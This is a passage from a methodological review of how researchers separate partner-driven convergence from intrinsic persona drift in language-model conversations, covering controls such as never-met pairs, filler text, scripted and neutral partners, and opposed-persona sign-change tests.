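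Reitter and Moore (2007), in *Predicting Success in Dialogue*, used such rules to study 128 dialogues in which one person guided another along a route on a map. They checked whether rules in the second half of a dialogue had also occurred in its first half, and then whether they had occurred in the first half of an unrelated dialogue, where no influence was possible. They dropped ten seconds from the middle so that immediate echoes would not count, and excluded word-for-word repetition. Rules recurred more often within a dialogue than across dialogues.

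In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) adapted this method to language models. They wrote 17 language personas, including a poetic one, an anxious one that jumps between ideas and a no-nonsense one, and assigned them to copies of GPT-4o. Every persona talked once with every other about what makes a day a good day, and Kandra and colleagues kept 124 of the 136 conversations. For each rule in the second half of a conversation, they checked whether the other speaker had used it in the first half, and whether a random speaker in a different conversation had done so.

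Kandra and colleagues counted only the other speaker's earlier uses of a grammatical rule, whereas Reitter and Moore had counted either speaker's. The difference matters a lot for models, because a persona that talks in fragments will do so in both halves of a conversation, while most speakers in other conversations will not. If the persona's own earlier fragments counted, rules would recur more within conversations than across them even if neither speaker had adapted to the other. A model's tendency to continue the pattern of its own replies would add to this false effect.

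With that source removed, being in the same conversation still had an effect of 0.198 on the log-odds scale for GPT-4o, compared with 0.228 in 650 human telephone calls. For GPT-4o, the chance of finding a typical rule in the first half rises from about 11.6% for a stranger to 13.8% for the actual partner, and in the telephone calls it rises from about 5.1% to 6.3%. The standard errors are 0.056 and 0.023, so the difference between GPT-4o and people could easily be due to chance. A smaller model, Llama-3-8B, also showed a significant effect, but Kandra and colleagues report it as 0.364 in their text and 0.505 in their results table.

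This is good evidence of partner-driven convergence in sentence structure. All the conversations had the same topic, both comparisons set a second half against a first half, and a general return to the default assistant would have affected real pairs and pairs that never met alike. Subtopics could still account for some of the effect. The method also can't show who adapted to whom. If A picks up a construction from B early on, and B, who has used it all along, uses it again in the second half, the method counts B as having adapted to A. The result is also limited to sentence structure, which is only one part of a persona.

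The twelve missing conversations had ended in loops, in which the agents traded farewells or agreed with each other in short, nearly identical sentences. Leaving them out removes the most extreme convergence in the data, so the remaining 124 conversations may understate how alike the agents became. But loops are poor evidence of a partner's influence, because farewells are so similar across conversations that looping speakers who never met would also score as very similar. Reporting the effect with and without the loops would show how much it depends on them.

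### Two personas that grow more alike

Kandra and colleagues then followed a single pair of personas, one "smooth and reassuring" and the other "analytical and precise", through 520 conversations, keeping 506 for GPT-4o. They cut each conversation into 200-word sections. For each section, they pooled each persona's grammar rules across all the conversations and measured how much the two personas' rule frequencies differed. The difference shrank as the conversations went on, fastest at the start, and they interpreted this as gradual mutual adaptation.

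This second analysis does not compare real pairs with pairs that never met, and fading alone could produce the same pattern. If each persona lost 5% of its remaining distance to the shared default in every section, the gap between them would also shrink by 5% per section. After eleven steps the gap would be 57% of its original size, with the largest drop at the start, even though neither persona had responded to the other. *Persistent Personas?* found that assigned personas do fade in this way in long dialogues, so fading is a realistic alternative explanation.

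Shuffling the partners within these 506 conversations would not separate partner-driven convergence from intrinsic drift. The analysis pools each persona's rules before comparing them, so every reshuffling gives the same gap. Scoring each conversation separately would not be enough either, because the smooth persona always talked with the analytical one, and an influence common to all the conversations would also appear in the pairs that never met.

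The control requires conversations in which each persona talks with someone else or with a copy of itself. If the two personas became similar just as quickly in those conversations, fading alone would be enough to explain the convergence. Kandra and colleagues ran each persona against itself to confirm that the personas differed, but they stopped those conversations at about 800 words, a third of the length of the main ones, and did not track the gap between the personas from section to section.

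### A model in place of a human speaker

Another kind of comparison sets a model's reply against a person's reply to the same message. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, gave models the first five turns of a conversation between two people and had them take over one side from the sixth turn. The other person's turns stayed as they were. The conversations came from collections of everyday dialogues written by learners of English, film scripts and radio interviews. The sixteen models were eight sizes of Llama 3 and Gemma 3, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning is the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

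Blevins and colleagues measured how closely each model reply matched the turn before it. They compared this with two baselines, a random utterance from the same collection and the human reply that the model had replaced. They tested 16 models on three collections, which makes 48 cases. The table gives the share of cases in which the models matched the preceding turn significantly better than each baseline did.

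| What the reply shares with the preceding turn | Better than a random utterance | Better than the human reply |
|---|---|---|
| Names and other proper nouns | 100% | 35.4% |
| Words in general | 85.4% | 79.2% |
| Length | 81.3% | 62.5% |
| Function words, depending on the class | 37.5–87.5% | 10.4–56.3% |

The length figures may be unreliable. In the detailed results, each of the sixteen models has exactly the same length scores for film scripts as for radio interviews, so at least one of the two sets is probably wrong.

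The random utterance is a weaker control than a well-matched never-met pair because it can come from any topic and any turn, so a model could beat it just by staying on topic. The human reply controls for topic much more strictly, because it answered the same message at the same point in the same conversation. It shares even the subtopic, which never-met pairs leave uncontrolled. But the person who wrote it may have been adapting too, so a model that only equals the human reply may still be strongly influenced by its partner.

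A model's general habits can also make it match a partner better than the human reply does. The largest pretrained Llama model used few quantifiers, words such as "some" and "many", whether or not the preceding turn contained any. Only 27% of those turns did, so a speaker who rarely uses quantifiers will match most turns without adapting. The model therefore seemed to match its partners' use of quantifiers better than people did.

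Pretrained models generally matched the preceding turn more closely than instruction-tuned ones. In the everyday dialogues, 66–69% of the words in their replies were absent from the preceding turn, compared with 70–76% for instruction-tuned models and 76% for people. But instruction-tuned models repeated proper nouns more often than people did, while pretrained models stayed near the human level.

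In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) examined the models' replies at 1,901 points per model in the everyday dialogues. Eberstadt counted the grammar rules each reply shared with the preceding human turn and those it shared with a human turn from an unrelated conversation. Both counts use the same reply, so its length and the model's general habits cannot by themselves create a difference.

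All sixteen models shared more rules with the real turn than with unrelated turns. Every instruction-tuned model had more total overlap with the real turn than either its pretrained version or the human reply. But instruction-tuned models also overlapped more with unrelated turns, because their replies contained more kinds of rules. The extra overlap with the real turn was about 1.18 on the log-odds scale for pretrained models and 0.87 for instruction-tuned ones, so comparing against unrelated turns reversed the ranking of the two groups. Some of the extra overlap may still come from the topic, as Eberstadt notes, since the unrelated turns were usually about something else.

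Similarity to the last message could also be a brief echo that leaves the persona unchanged. Blevins and colleagues compared each model's first reply after taking over a character with all five turns before it. On most measures, the reply resembled that character's earlier turns more than the partner's, just as people's replies resemble their own earlier turns more than the other person's. So the models were continuing the character as well as echoing their partner.

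## Neutral, scripted and absent partners

Comparing speakers who never met shows, after the fact, how alike two speakers would have been without contact. An experimenter can also remove the partner's influence beforehand by running the same model without a partner or with one that should have little effect. The main control conditions differ in what is in the model's context when it answers the test questions.

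| Condition | Long context | Same topic | Model's own replies | Partner's words | Partner reacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | no | no | no | no | no |
| Same task alone | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Filler of equal length | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Scripted partner | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Live neutral partner | yes | yes | yes | yes, with little persona | yes |
| Main conversation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

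The difference between two rows reflects the combined effect of everything that differs between them. If a model behaves differently after the main conversation than after filler, for example, the cause could be the topic, the model's own replies or the partner. Subtracting rows to isolate the partner's effect works only if the effects are additive, which they aren't if a long context makes a model easier for a partner to influence.

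### Working without a partner

The simplest control gives the model only the test question and its system prompt, if it has one. Repeating this many times measures the model's baseline answers before any conversation and how much they vary at random. If the answers in the main condition differ from this baseline, something about the conversation changed them, but the cause could be any factor in the table.

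In a solo control, the model does the same task alone. For example, if two models wrote a story together in the main condition, one model gets the same instructions and writes a story of about the same length. The topic stays the same, and the model can still imitate its own earlier text. Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) used a solo writing task with GPT-3.5 agents. If the persona drifts as far alone as it does with a partner, a partner isn't necessary for the drift. If it drifts further with a partner, having one matters, though perhaps only because the partner brought new information or gave the model someone to address.

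A monologue is also a different kind of text from a conversation. A deferential persona may seem to fade in a monologue only because it has nobody to defer to. Chat models also usually stop after one reply, so the experimenter has to keep sending messages such as "please continue". These messages amount to a minimal scripted partner that treats the model as an assistant.

### Filler in place of a coding session

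A long context can change a model's answers even if nothing in it is relevant, so *ContextEcho* included a control with filler text. The study used 57 records of long sessions, mostly programming, in which people worked with a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs programs. The main comparison used one session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 steps, which the researchers forked at 12 points. Each tested model read session text up to the fork and then answered five questions, such as what its favourite programming language was. In the control condition, it instead read lorem ipsum, a mock-Latin placeholder text, with the same number of characters and turn structure.

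A default assistant tends to answer such questions by saying it has no preferences. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated every answer from 0 (an unhedged personal view) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session. It was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points, it ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nemotron Super 120B.

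The change was quite specific. Plain factual questions, such as the capital of France, produced no gap in 21 of the 22 models that answered them. Questions such as "Who are you?" produced a gap of only 0.09, averaged over six models that drifted. So the models still described themselves much as before, but they had become readier to express tastes and opinions. They also became wordier, by a measure that involves no judge. When the researchers asked four Anthropic models for a single command and nothing else, the median reply was 1.5 to 10 times as long after a real session as after filler, depending on the model and the session.

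The filler control rules out length and turn structure as explanations for the gap. To find out which part of the content was responsible, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5 on the full collection of sessions, replacing the true session with either a shuffled version or an unrelated real session. Both moved the model about as much as the true session did, with differences of less than 0.02 points. Content-free text did not produce a comparable shift.

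The exact course of a session therefore mattered little, which is evidence against a pull from one particular developer's persona. It does not rule out a pull common to developers, since most of them treated the model as a colleague on a technical job, and a shuffled transcript still contains their words.

Filler is not neutral either. In the same experiments, the real session lowered the score by 0.20 compared with lorem ipsum, but by 0.68 compared with no earlier text. If both figures come from the same session answers, lorem ipsum alone lowered the score by about 0.48, more than two thirds of the total. The cause might be the length of the filler or the oddness of a user sending pages of mock Latin. Either way, a gap measured against filler can greatly understate how far a model has moved from its behaviour in a fresh conversation.

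A filler baseline can also hide drift altogether. Claude Opus 4.1 is counted as not drifting, with a gap of −0.05, but its average score after filler was only 0.88, so the score had little room to fall. The filler may already have caused drift, or the model may express opinions freely in any context. Telling which would require its score in a fresh conversation.

#### How much depends on the judge

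In the comparison of many models, the choice of judge made little difference to the average gap. GPT-5 rescored 19 models' answers from a late point in the session and found the same mean gap as Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.32), although the two judges gave identical scores to only 61% of answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to drift under only one judge, but this disagreement disappeared when the researchers collected 25 answers per question.

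For Claude Sonnet 5 across all 57 sessions, the result depended on the judge. The main judge found an average gap of 0.17, while the averages of five judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, with a consensus of 0.04 on a three-point scale. It is therefore uncertain whether this model drifted at all. The ranking of models depended less on the judge, since every judge found larger gaps for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

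Newer models differ just as widely. In September 2026, the researchers found a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, the largest in the study, compared with 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. Claude Opus 4.8 had a gap of only 0.04 in July, so later releases are not always more stable.

#### Another model's transcript

All 23 models read the same session, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had conducted. For most of them, another model's replies therefore appeared where their own would normally be. The researchers point out that this measures how a manner of speaking carries over from another model's transcript, and does not test drift in the models' own sessions.

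Models tend to continue the pattern of the turns they take to be their own, so a model could become more opinionated by copying Claude's turns, even if the developer had no influence on it and it had no tendency to drift on its own. The gap therefore can't count as either partner-driven convergence or intrinsic drift. Sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, moved Claude Sonnet 5 about twice as much as sessions from OpenAI's Codex, which fits this explanation, though the people and tasks also differed.

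#### Early onset, summaries and reminders

Across the 57 sessions, the gap was present by the first tenth of a session and then declined slightly. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 0.68 after a single step of the main session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap after five steps and a gap of 0.68 after 25. Gradual fading of instructions is a poor explanation for changes this fast.

When a session outgrows the context window, the coding tool replaces its earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of only −0.03, within the ±0.08 that the researchers had set as negligible, so removing much of the original wording did not appear to bring back the default assistant. In the main session, however, they measured the gap 100 steps after compaction. A model that drifts within 25 steps could have returned to the default and drifted again by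 then.

A reminder worked much better. The researchers inserted a short exchange that told the model it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and showed it how to answer with a bare command. In ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91. Exchanges in the same format about unrelated topics, such as unit conversions, raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16, so part of the recovery did not depend on mentioning the persona.

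The rest is hard to interpret because the reminder practically contains the answer to a question about favourite programming languages. The reminder also raised the scores of models that hadn't drifted, and the researchers regard its effect as a general boost to compliance. Its success shows that the shift is easy to override but provides little evidence about the cause.

### A partner who follows a script

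In a scripted conversation, the model writes its own replies, but the partner's messages are fixed beforehand. For *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) had a model write the user's side of 100 conversations of 100 turns each, covering entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. They then sent the same messages to three models, testing each with a sarcastic persona, a cold persona and no assigned persona. A judge model scored the resulting 90,000 replies for qualities such as empathy and negative emotion.

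Every persona receives the same scripted messages, so differences between users cannot explain why the cold persona and the default assistant differ at turn 80. The default assistant, which runs without a persona, also serves as a matched baseline. If the cold persona grows warmer while the baseline stays level, the change is unlikely to be a general effect of long conversations. But a distressed user may make a cold model warmer and have no visible effect on one that is already warm. Testing for this requires a second script with the same facts and a different manner.

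#### What breaking the loop changes

In a live conversation, each side influences the other, and the two can amplify or calm each other. When the partner follows a script, the model can't influence what the partner says.

A scripted partner can influence a model more than a live one does, because its position stays fixed. Suppose that a model with no drift of its own starts at 0, its live partner starts at 10, and each moves a tenth of the way towards the other every turn. They converge on 5, and after eight turns the model has reached 5 × (1 − 0.8⁸) = 4.2. With a scripted partner that stays at 10, the model reaches 10 × (1 − 0.9⁸) = 5.7 by the same turn and continues towards 10. If live partners amplify each other instead, the live conversation will produce the larger shift.

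An experimenter can separate the effect of a partner's words from the effect of its responsiveness by recording the partner's messages in a live conversation and replaying them to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copy receives the same messages in the same order, but the partner no longer responds to what the copy writes. A difference between the live and replayed conversations, averaged over many pairs, then comes from the loss of responsiveness.

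#### When the script stops fitting

Recorded messages are difficult to reuse with a new model because each one answers something the original model wrote. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) studied this problem with 89 recorded coding sessions. For instance, a developer may have complained that the agent saved a change too early, but the complaint makes no sense if a new agent waits.

One of the simulated users worked from a conditional script, a list of the real user's later messages and the conditions for sending each one. When the agent left the recorded path, no message fitted, and the simulated user mostly accepted whatever the agent had done or told it to carry on. In 96.1% of its replays, it responded this passively at least once at a point where the real user had stepped in. For the other simulated users, the share was between 1.7% and 5.6%.

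In an experiment on persona drift, this failure would be worse than random noise, because the script fits less well the further the model drifts from the recording. A flexible script like this one becomes blander as the model changes, while a completely fixed script would still include complaints about things that never happened. Either way, the partner seems inattentive, and the model's response to that could look like intrinsic drift. Messages written without any replies in view, like those of Reani and colleagues, should have less of this problem because they can't refer to particular answers, but they may also sound less like conversation.

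Kim and colleagues replaced the script with a list of what the user wanted, how the user judged success and what had prompted each request. A model wrote new messages from this list. To check whether the simulated user responded to the agent's conduct, they ran one agent that repeated the actions the real user had objected to and one that avoided them. The agent that avoided them did better in 66.3% of comparisons with the simulated user, and in 55.6% with the scripted user, a result that chance could explain.

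The new simulated user was more realistic, but in 52% of the replays it asked for extra work that the real user had never requested. A partner that can adapt brings back the feedback loop and also introduces the habits of the model playing that partner.

#### One side fixed, and a claim that drift levels off

In Dongre and colleagues' simulations of online shopping and flight booking, the service agent gave every model the same replies. The model under test played the customer, as did the reference model, GPT-4.1. Differences between the customers therefore can't come from differences in the agent's replies.

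The divergence from GPT-4.1 stayed within a fairly narrow band over the conversation and sometimes fell slightly. Dongre and colleagues conclude that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit, and that reminders lower this level. In the customer simulations, reminders reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12%.

A constant difference between the tested model and GPT-4.1 is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models read the same conversation. If the agent's formal replies make both customers more formal by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same even though both have converged on the agent. The measure detects only changes that the two models don't share. Detecting shared changes would require comparing each customer with its own baseline or changing the agent's manner.

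The statistical argument for a stable level has a further problem. In their regression of each turn's change on the current divergence, Dongre and colleagues take a negative slope as the sign of a force that restores balance. But suppose there is no drift or restoring force at all, and the divergence is a constant c plus independent noise eₜ. The change from one turn to the next is then eₜ₊₁ − eₜ. A turn with unusually high noise will probably precede a fall, and the slope is

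Cov(eₜ₊₁ − eₜ, eₜ) / Var(eₜ) = −1

Four of their six fitted slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.25, about what pure noise would give. In the two-pull formula, a slope of −1 would mean that the persona reaches its endpoint in a single turn. The data therefore fit a divergence that fluctuates around a fixed level from the start, and provide little evidence that it approaches that level gradually.

The slope for LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders is −2.44, so each turn would multiply the divergence's distance from its supposed stable level, estimated at 17.6, by 1 − 2.44 = −1.44. The divergence would alternate above and below that level by growing amounts and never settle. For LLaMA-3.1-70B, the estimated level rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent fall.

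They also ran an eight-turn rewriting task with a script that pushed the model away from its instructions. The system prompt required a formal academic tone, and the user then asked for a more conversational style, a personal anecdote and further departures from the rules. A model that drifts in this task is doing what its partner requests. Neither experiment is long enough to show what happens later. In *Persistent Personas?*, assigned personas were still fading in dialogues of more than 100 rounds.

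### A live partner with little persona

A live neutral partner reads and answers the model's replies, which keeps the conversation natural. The experimenter tells this partner to show as little character as possible. A difference from the main condition suggests that the main partner's persona mattered, since both conditions have a partner that responds.

The friend in the ADHD experiment by Leins and colleagues was a partner of this type. DeepSeek V4 Flash played the friend in all 1,200 conversations and produced 14 of the 28 turns in each. It was also one of the four models that played the student, so it played both roles in a quarter of the conversations.

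Leins and colleagues left out students with mild symptoms because earlier work had found that they hardly drifted. That finding is consistent with drift towards either the default assistant or the friend, since a student with mild symptoms starts close to both the default assistant and a friend without symptoms. The friend's questions may also matter, because symptoms show most easily in stories about lectures and homework. Once those stories run out, a student may have fewer chances to show symptoms even if its persona is intact.

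#### Why neutral partners still pull

A partner always has some position on the scale that the experimenter is measuring. A model asked to be neutral is usually polite, brief and helpful, which is close to the default assistant, so it speeds up the other model's return to that default.

Suppose that a cold persona starts at 0 on a scale of warmth, that the default assistant is at 10, and that the model moves a tenth of its remaining distance to the default each turn. Without a partner, it would reach 5.7 after eight turns. A bland partner at 10 that pulls with the same strength brings it to 8.3, and an effusive partner at 20 brings it to 12.5. The result with the effusive partner is 4.2 points higher than with the bland one and 6.8 points higher than with no partner. The 4.2 correctly measures the effect of replacing one partner with the other, but it understates the effusive partner's full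 influence because the 8.3 includes the bland partner's pull as well as intrinsic drift.

Subject matter also affects drift. In *The Assistant Axis*, which used conversations of up to 15 turns, models drifted away from the default assistant when the topic was therapy or philosophy, but barely drifted during coding and writing. A neutral partner who keeps to businesslike topics will therefore make the default assistant look stable, while an equally bland partner who talks about its feelings may not.

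*ContextEcho* seems to contradict this, because it found that models moved away from the assistant's manner in coding sessions. But its sessions were far longer, another model had written the replies, and it scored answers instead of activations. The two kinds of measurement can give different results. When the researchers pushed the activations of one open model, Qwen3-32B, back towards the assistant end of the axis, its answers did not become more assistant-like.

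Experiments can guard against the quirks of a single partner by using several neutral partners, which should differ in manner and come from different models but keep to the same topics. If the persona ends in the same place with all of them, the result doesn't depend on one particular partner. If the endpoints differ, their spread shows how much the choice of a "neutral" partner matters. Even close agreement can't rule out an influence that all the partners share, such as a resemblance to the default assistant.

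### Checking whether the partner has drifted

A neutral partner is usually a language model too, so it can drift for the same reasons. If it takes on the persona of the model it talks to, it will support that persona and make intrinsic drift look smaller than it is. If it slides into the role of an assistant, it will pull the other model more strongly towards its default persona.

Developers know well that simulated users can slide into the assistant's role. *PersonaForge* (2026) gives every simulated user fixed rules to prevent this. The user must write short messages, ask one question at a time, check the numbers it receives, show no awareness of being an AI and end the conversation when the task is complete.

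The most direct check is to test the partner too. Questioning it repeatedly on forks of the conversation, as Luo and Laban did with their simulated clients, measures its position at every stage. The analysis can then use those measurements instead of assuming that the partner's position didn't change.

Experimenters also need to check the partner's ordinary messages, because a model's description of itself can differ from how it talks. Leins and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models kept answering direct questions in character while the character faded from their conversation. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) has a judge rate a simulated user's consistency from 1 to 5 on the user's turns alone, with the assistant's turns shown only as context. The lowest rating describes a user who has no persona and could be anyone. A neutral partner should fit that description, so a judge would have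 to look instead for signs of character that increase over time.

A check for drift in the partner also needs the right standard of comparison. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a simulated user with its original prompt, its earlier messages and a set of known facts. Comparison with earlier messages catches contradictions well, but a partner that changes gradually may never contradict itself, so comparison with the prompt is better suited to detecting slow drift.

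*PersonaChatBench* (2026) checks a simulated user's coherence, responsiveness and decision to stop, and reports the results separately from the assistant's score. It doesn't count a reasoned change of mind as an inconsistency. Separate reporting is safer than discarding every conversation in which the partner drifted. If warm models make a neutral partner warm, discarding those conversations would remove the warmest models from the sample and make it look as if models stay cool with a neutral partner. Experimenters can report results with and without the affected conversations to show whether excluding them changes the findings.

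These checks can miss faults in the simulated user. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested them by replaying real sessions with a normal simulated user and again with one that had been altered, for example in its goal, language or writing style, to see whether the scores fell. Three earlier sets of measures detected five or six of the ten kinds of fault planted, and the combined scores were even better for users instructed to accept broken work. A new set of measures detected all ten.

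The standard for detection was lenient, because only one measure in a set had to show a reliable fall. Filtering individual conversations was harder. When Zhou and colleagues set a cut-off that let through only 5% of the altered users, their persona score also rejected 32% of the real people, and the best earlier measure rejected 72%. The planted changes were also present from early in the conversation, whereas a neutral partner is likely to change gradually. An experimenter could adapt the method by planting slow changes of known size in the partner and finding the smallest one that the check detects.

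## Partners with opposed personas

Even a bland partner has some position and pulls the model towards it. An experimenter can account for this by running the same model with two partners that should pull it in opposite directions. For a model of average warmth, one partner might be gushing and the other cold. Movement caused by the partner should reverse direction when the experimenter swaps partners, while intrinsic drift should go in the same direction with both.

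### The arithmetic of the sign change

In the two-pull example, the responsive model started at 0 and ended at 6.5 with a partner at 10 and at −3.5 with a partner at −10. The partner's effect is half the difference between these endpoints, (6.5 + 3.5)/2 = 5, and the intrinsic shift is their average, 1.5. The indifferent model ended at 6.5 with both partners, so the partner's effect is 0 and the intrinsic shift is 6.5.

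The figure of 1.5 needs some care, because the responsive model would have settled at 3 if it had no partner at all. In the two-pull formula the endpoint is

(1 − w)a + wp, where w = k/(r + k)

so w is the partner's share of the total pull. With partners at d and −d, half the difference is wd and the average is (1 − w)a. The average is therefore where the model would settle with a partner who sat exactly at its starting point and held it back a little. An experimenter who knows the partners' positions can correct for this. Here w = 5/10 = 0.5, so a = 1.5/0.5 = 3.

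The first turn gives the same information. The responsive model moved to 1.30 with one partner and to −0.70 with the other. Half the difference is kd = 1, so k = 0.1, and the average is ra = 0.3. The rate at which either curve levels off gives r + k = 0.2, so r = 0.1 and a = 3. With only one partner, there would be one equation too few to find k, r and a.

For personas with many dimensions, let x₊ and x₋ be the model's endpoints with partners at p₊ and p₋. The partner's share is then

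w = (x₊ − x₋) · (p₊ − p₋) / |p₊ − p₋|²

which again gives 10 × 20/400 = 0.5 in the example. Any part of x₊ − x₋ that points in another direction is an effect of the partner too, but it isn't imitation. A hostile partner might make a model apologetic, for instance, without making it hostile.

The partner's effect does not depend on the model's own baseline, so a noisy baseline cannot create a false pull as it did in the partnerward measure. Anything that shifts the model equally in both conditions, such as the topic or the length of the conversation, also cancels. Chance differences between conversations do not cancel. If individual endpoints have a standard deviation of σ and each partner has n conversations, the standard error of both the partner's effect and the average is σ/√(2n), which is about 0.5 when σ = 3 and n = 20.

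### When the two partners are not mirror images

The average of the two endpoints measures intrinsic drift only if the partners sit equally far from the model's baseline, on opposite sides. For example, a model that would stay at 0 by itself (a = 0, r = k = 0.1) ends at 5 with a partner at 10 and at −2 with a partner at −4. The average is 1.5, which looks just like the responsive model's intrinsic shift. Measuring the partners' positions makes it possible to correct for this. The partners are 14 apart and the endpoints are 7 apart, so w = 0.5. The partners' midpoint is 3, so their influence accounts for 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the intrinsic drift is 0.

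Experimenters can't assume that partners hold the opinions their prompts assign. Brockers and colleagues assigned models opinions from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), but on some topics, such as whether Bach was a greater composer than Stravinsky, models did not hold the extreme opinions they were assigned even before the discussion began.

A model may also yield more readily to one side. Suppose again that it has no drift of its own, but the partner at 10 pulls with k = 0.1 and the partner at −10 with k = 0.05. The endpoints are then 5 and −3.3, which average 0.8. The unequal pull cannot be detected with only two partners, because equal pulls and a small intrinsic drift would fit these endpoints just as well.

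The two effects are even harder to separate when disagreement strengthens a model's position. Suppose a model starts at 0, a partner at 10 draws it to 5, and arguing against a partner at −10 also moves it to 5. The test then gives a partner effect of 0 and an intrinsic shift of 5, although the partners caused all of the movement. The test does detect a model that moves away from both partners equally. If the model ends at −3 with the partner at 10 and at 3 with the partner at −10, the partner effect is −3, which indicates divergence.

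A third condition, with either no partner or a partner at the model's own baseline, resolves these cases. Each of these models would stay at 0 in that condition, so the averages of 0.8 and 5 can't be intrinsic drift. Testing partners at several distances, such as −10, −5, 5 and 10, would also show whether the pull grows in proportion to the distance, as the formula assumes.

The wording of the test questions can also produce what looks like intrinsic drift. Brockers and colleagues tested each statement alongside its negation. Some models, particularly Llama-3.1-8B, tended to agree with both, while Qwen2.5-7B tended to disagree with both. A model that becomes more inclined to agree will move up the scale whichever partner it talks to. Experimenters can cancel out this tendency by reversing the scores for the negated statement and averaging the two versions.

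### Opposed opinions in debates

The same experiment comes close to a sign-change test with many partner positions. Brockers and colleagues ran 25 discussions for every combination of five starting opinions per agent, on each of twelve topics, so an agent that started at 0 met partners on both sides. On most topics, the agents converged on the same point wherever they started, and most of the movement came in the first round. That point was often close to the answer the model gave when it had no assigned opinion.

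Brockers and colleagues estimated the partner's pull separately from the pull of the model's default stance. The partner's pull tended to be stronger in only two of the six models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, and those two also changed their opinions least. Because the partner accounted for a large share of only a small shift, this is not strong evidence that newer or more capable models follow their partners more. Brockers and colleagues also caution that the two models differ from the others in many ways besides capability.

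Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, changed the partner from an opponent to an ally. They wrote life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democrat agents and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. After each round, every agent rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10, and the researchers kept these ratings out of the conversation. They used another agent, told only that it was American, to show the model's default stance.

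On every topic but immigration, GPT-3.5's default leaned towards the Democrats, and the Republican agents moved a long way in that direction. Their opponents may have persuaded them, but Taubenfeld and colleagues found that Republicans paired with other Republicans also moved towards the default, even when the default agent took no part. The two-pull formula predicts no movement in the first round when both agents start from the same position, so this movement looks intrinsic. People, by contrast, tend to become more extreme in like-minded groups. The result doesn't rule out an effect from opponents. Testing for one would require comparing how far the Republicans moved when debating Democrats and when debating each other.

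Taubenfeld and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 answers from one of its own partisan agents and repeated the debates with the agents' prompts and life stories unchanged. Agents on both sides shifted towards the newly trained view. In the formula, this experiment changes a but not p, so it is better evidence for a pull towards the default than the debates alone. But training may also have changed how the agents read their life stories, so the shift may not come entirely from what happens during a debate.

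When two opponents shift by different amounts, the difference is weaker evidence of intrinsic drift. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that Republican agents shifted more than Democrat agents. The model's default position may be closer to the Democrats', or the Democrat agents may argue more persuasively, and the result of a debate between the two sides fits both explanations.

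### Creative and analytical storytellers

An early experiment with opposed personas shows how much a solo control can change the result. In *LLM Agents in Interaction*, Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one of two personality profiles. The creative profile was extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience, and the analytical profile was the reverse on all five traits. In the solo control, each agent filled in a standard 44-statement personality questionnaire, wrote a personal story of about 800 words, and then filled in the questionnaire again. In the interactive condition, each agent also read a story by an agent with the opposite profile before writing its own.

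| Trait | Analytical, before writing | Analytical, after writing alone | Analytical, after a creative partner's story | Creative, before writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 15 | 29 | 22 | 47 |
| Conscientiousness | 18 | 32 | 26 | 37 |
| Agreeableness | 11 | 21 | 18 | 41 |
| Extraversion | 15 | 17 | 17 | 35 |
| Neuroticism | 13 | 15 | 17 | 16 |

The creative agents' averages stayed within a point of where they began in every condition. The analytical agents moved towards the creative profile. On openness, those with partners covered (22 − 15)/(47 − 15) = 22% of the distance to their partners, while those who wrote alone covered 44% of the same distance. Without the solo condition, the 22% would have looked like a pull from the partner. Measured from the solo condition, the pull is (22 − 29)/(47 − 29) = −0.39, so the partner's story reduced the analytical agents' drift.

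Conscientiousness and agreeableness followed the same pattern. Only neuroticism rose further with a partner than without one, and the two profiles barely differed on that trait at the start. Frisch and Giulianelli conclude that the analytical agents were inconsistent and not aligning with their partners. They are right about the shift as a whole, but the partner did push three traits toward divergence.

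The questionnaire may have contributed to the shift. Agreeableness has nine statements, each scored from 1 to 5, so the lowest possible total is 9, and the analytical agents began at 11. Almost any disturbance would raise a score that low, and any rise would bring it closer to a creative partner's score. An experimenter also couldn't run the full sign-change test on these agents, because a partner could score at most two points below them. Personas near the middle of the scale would avoid both problems.

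#### The stories did converge

Frisch and Giulianelli counted words in each story in 62 categories, such as pronouns and positive emotions, and trained a simple classifier to identify the agent's profile from these counts. It was right for 98.5% of the stories that agents wrote alone and 66.15% of those they wrote after reading a partner's story. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time if the groups were equal in size.

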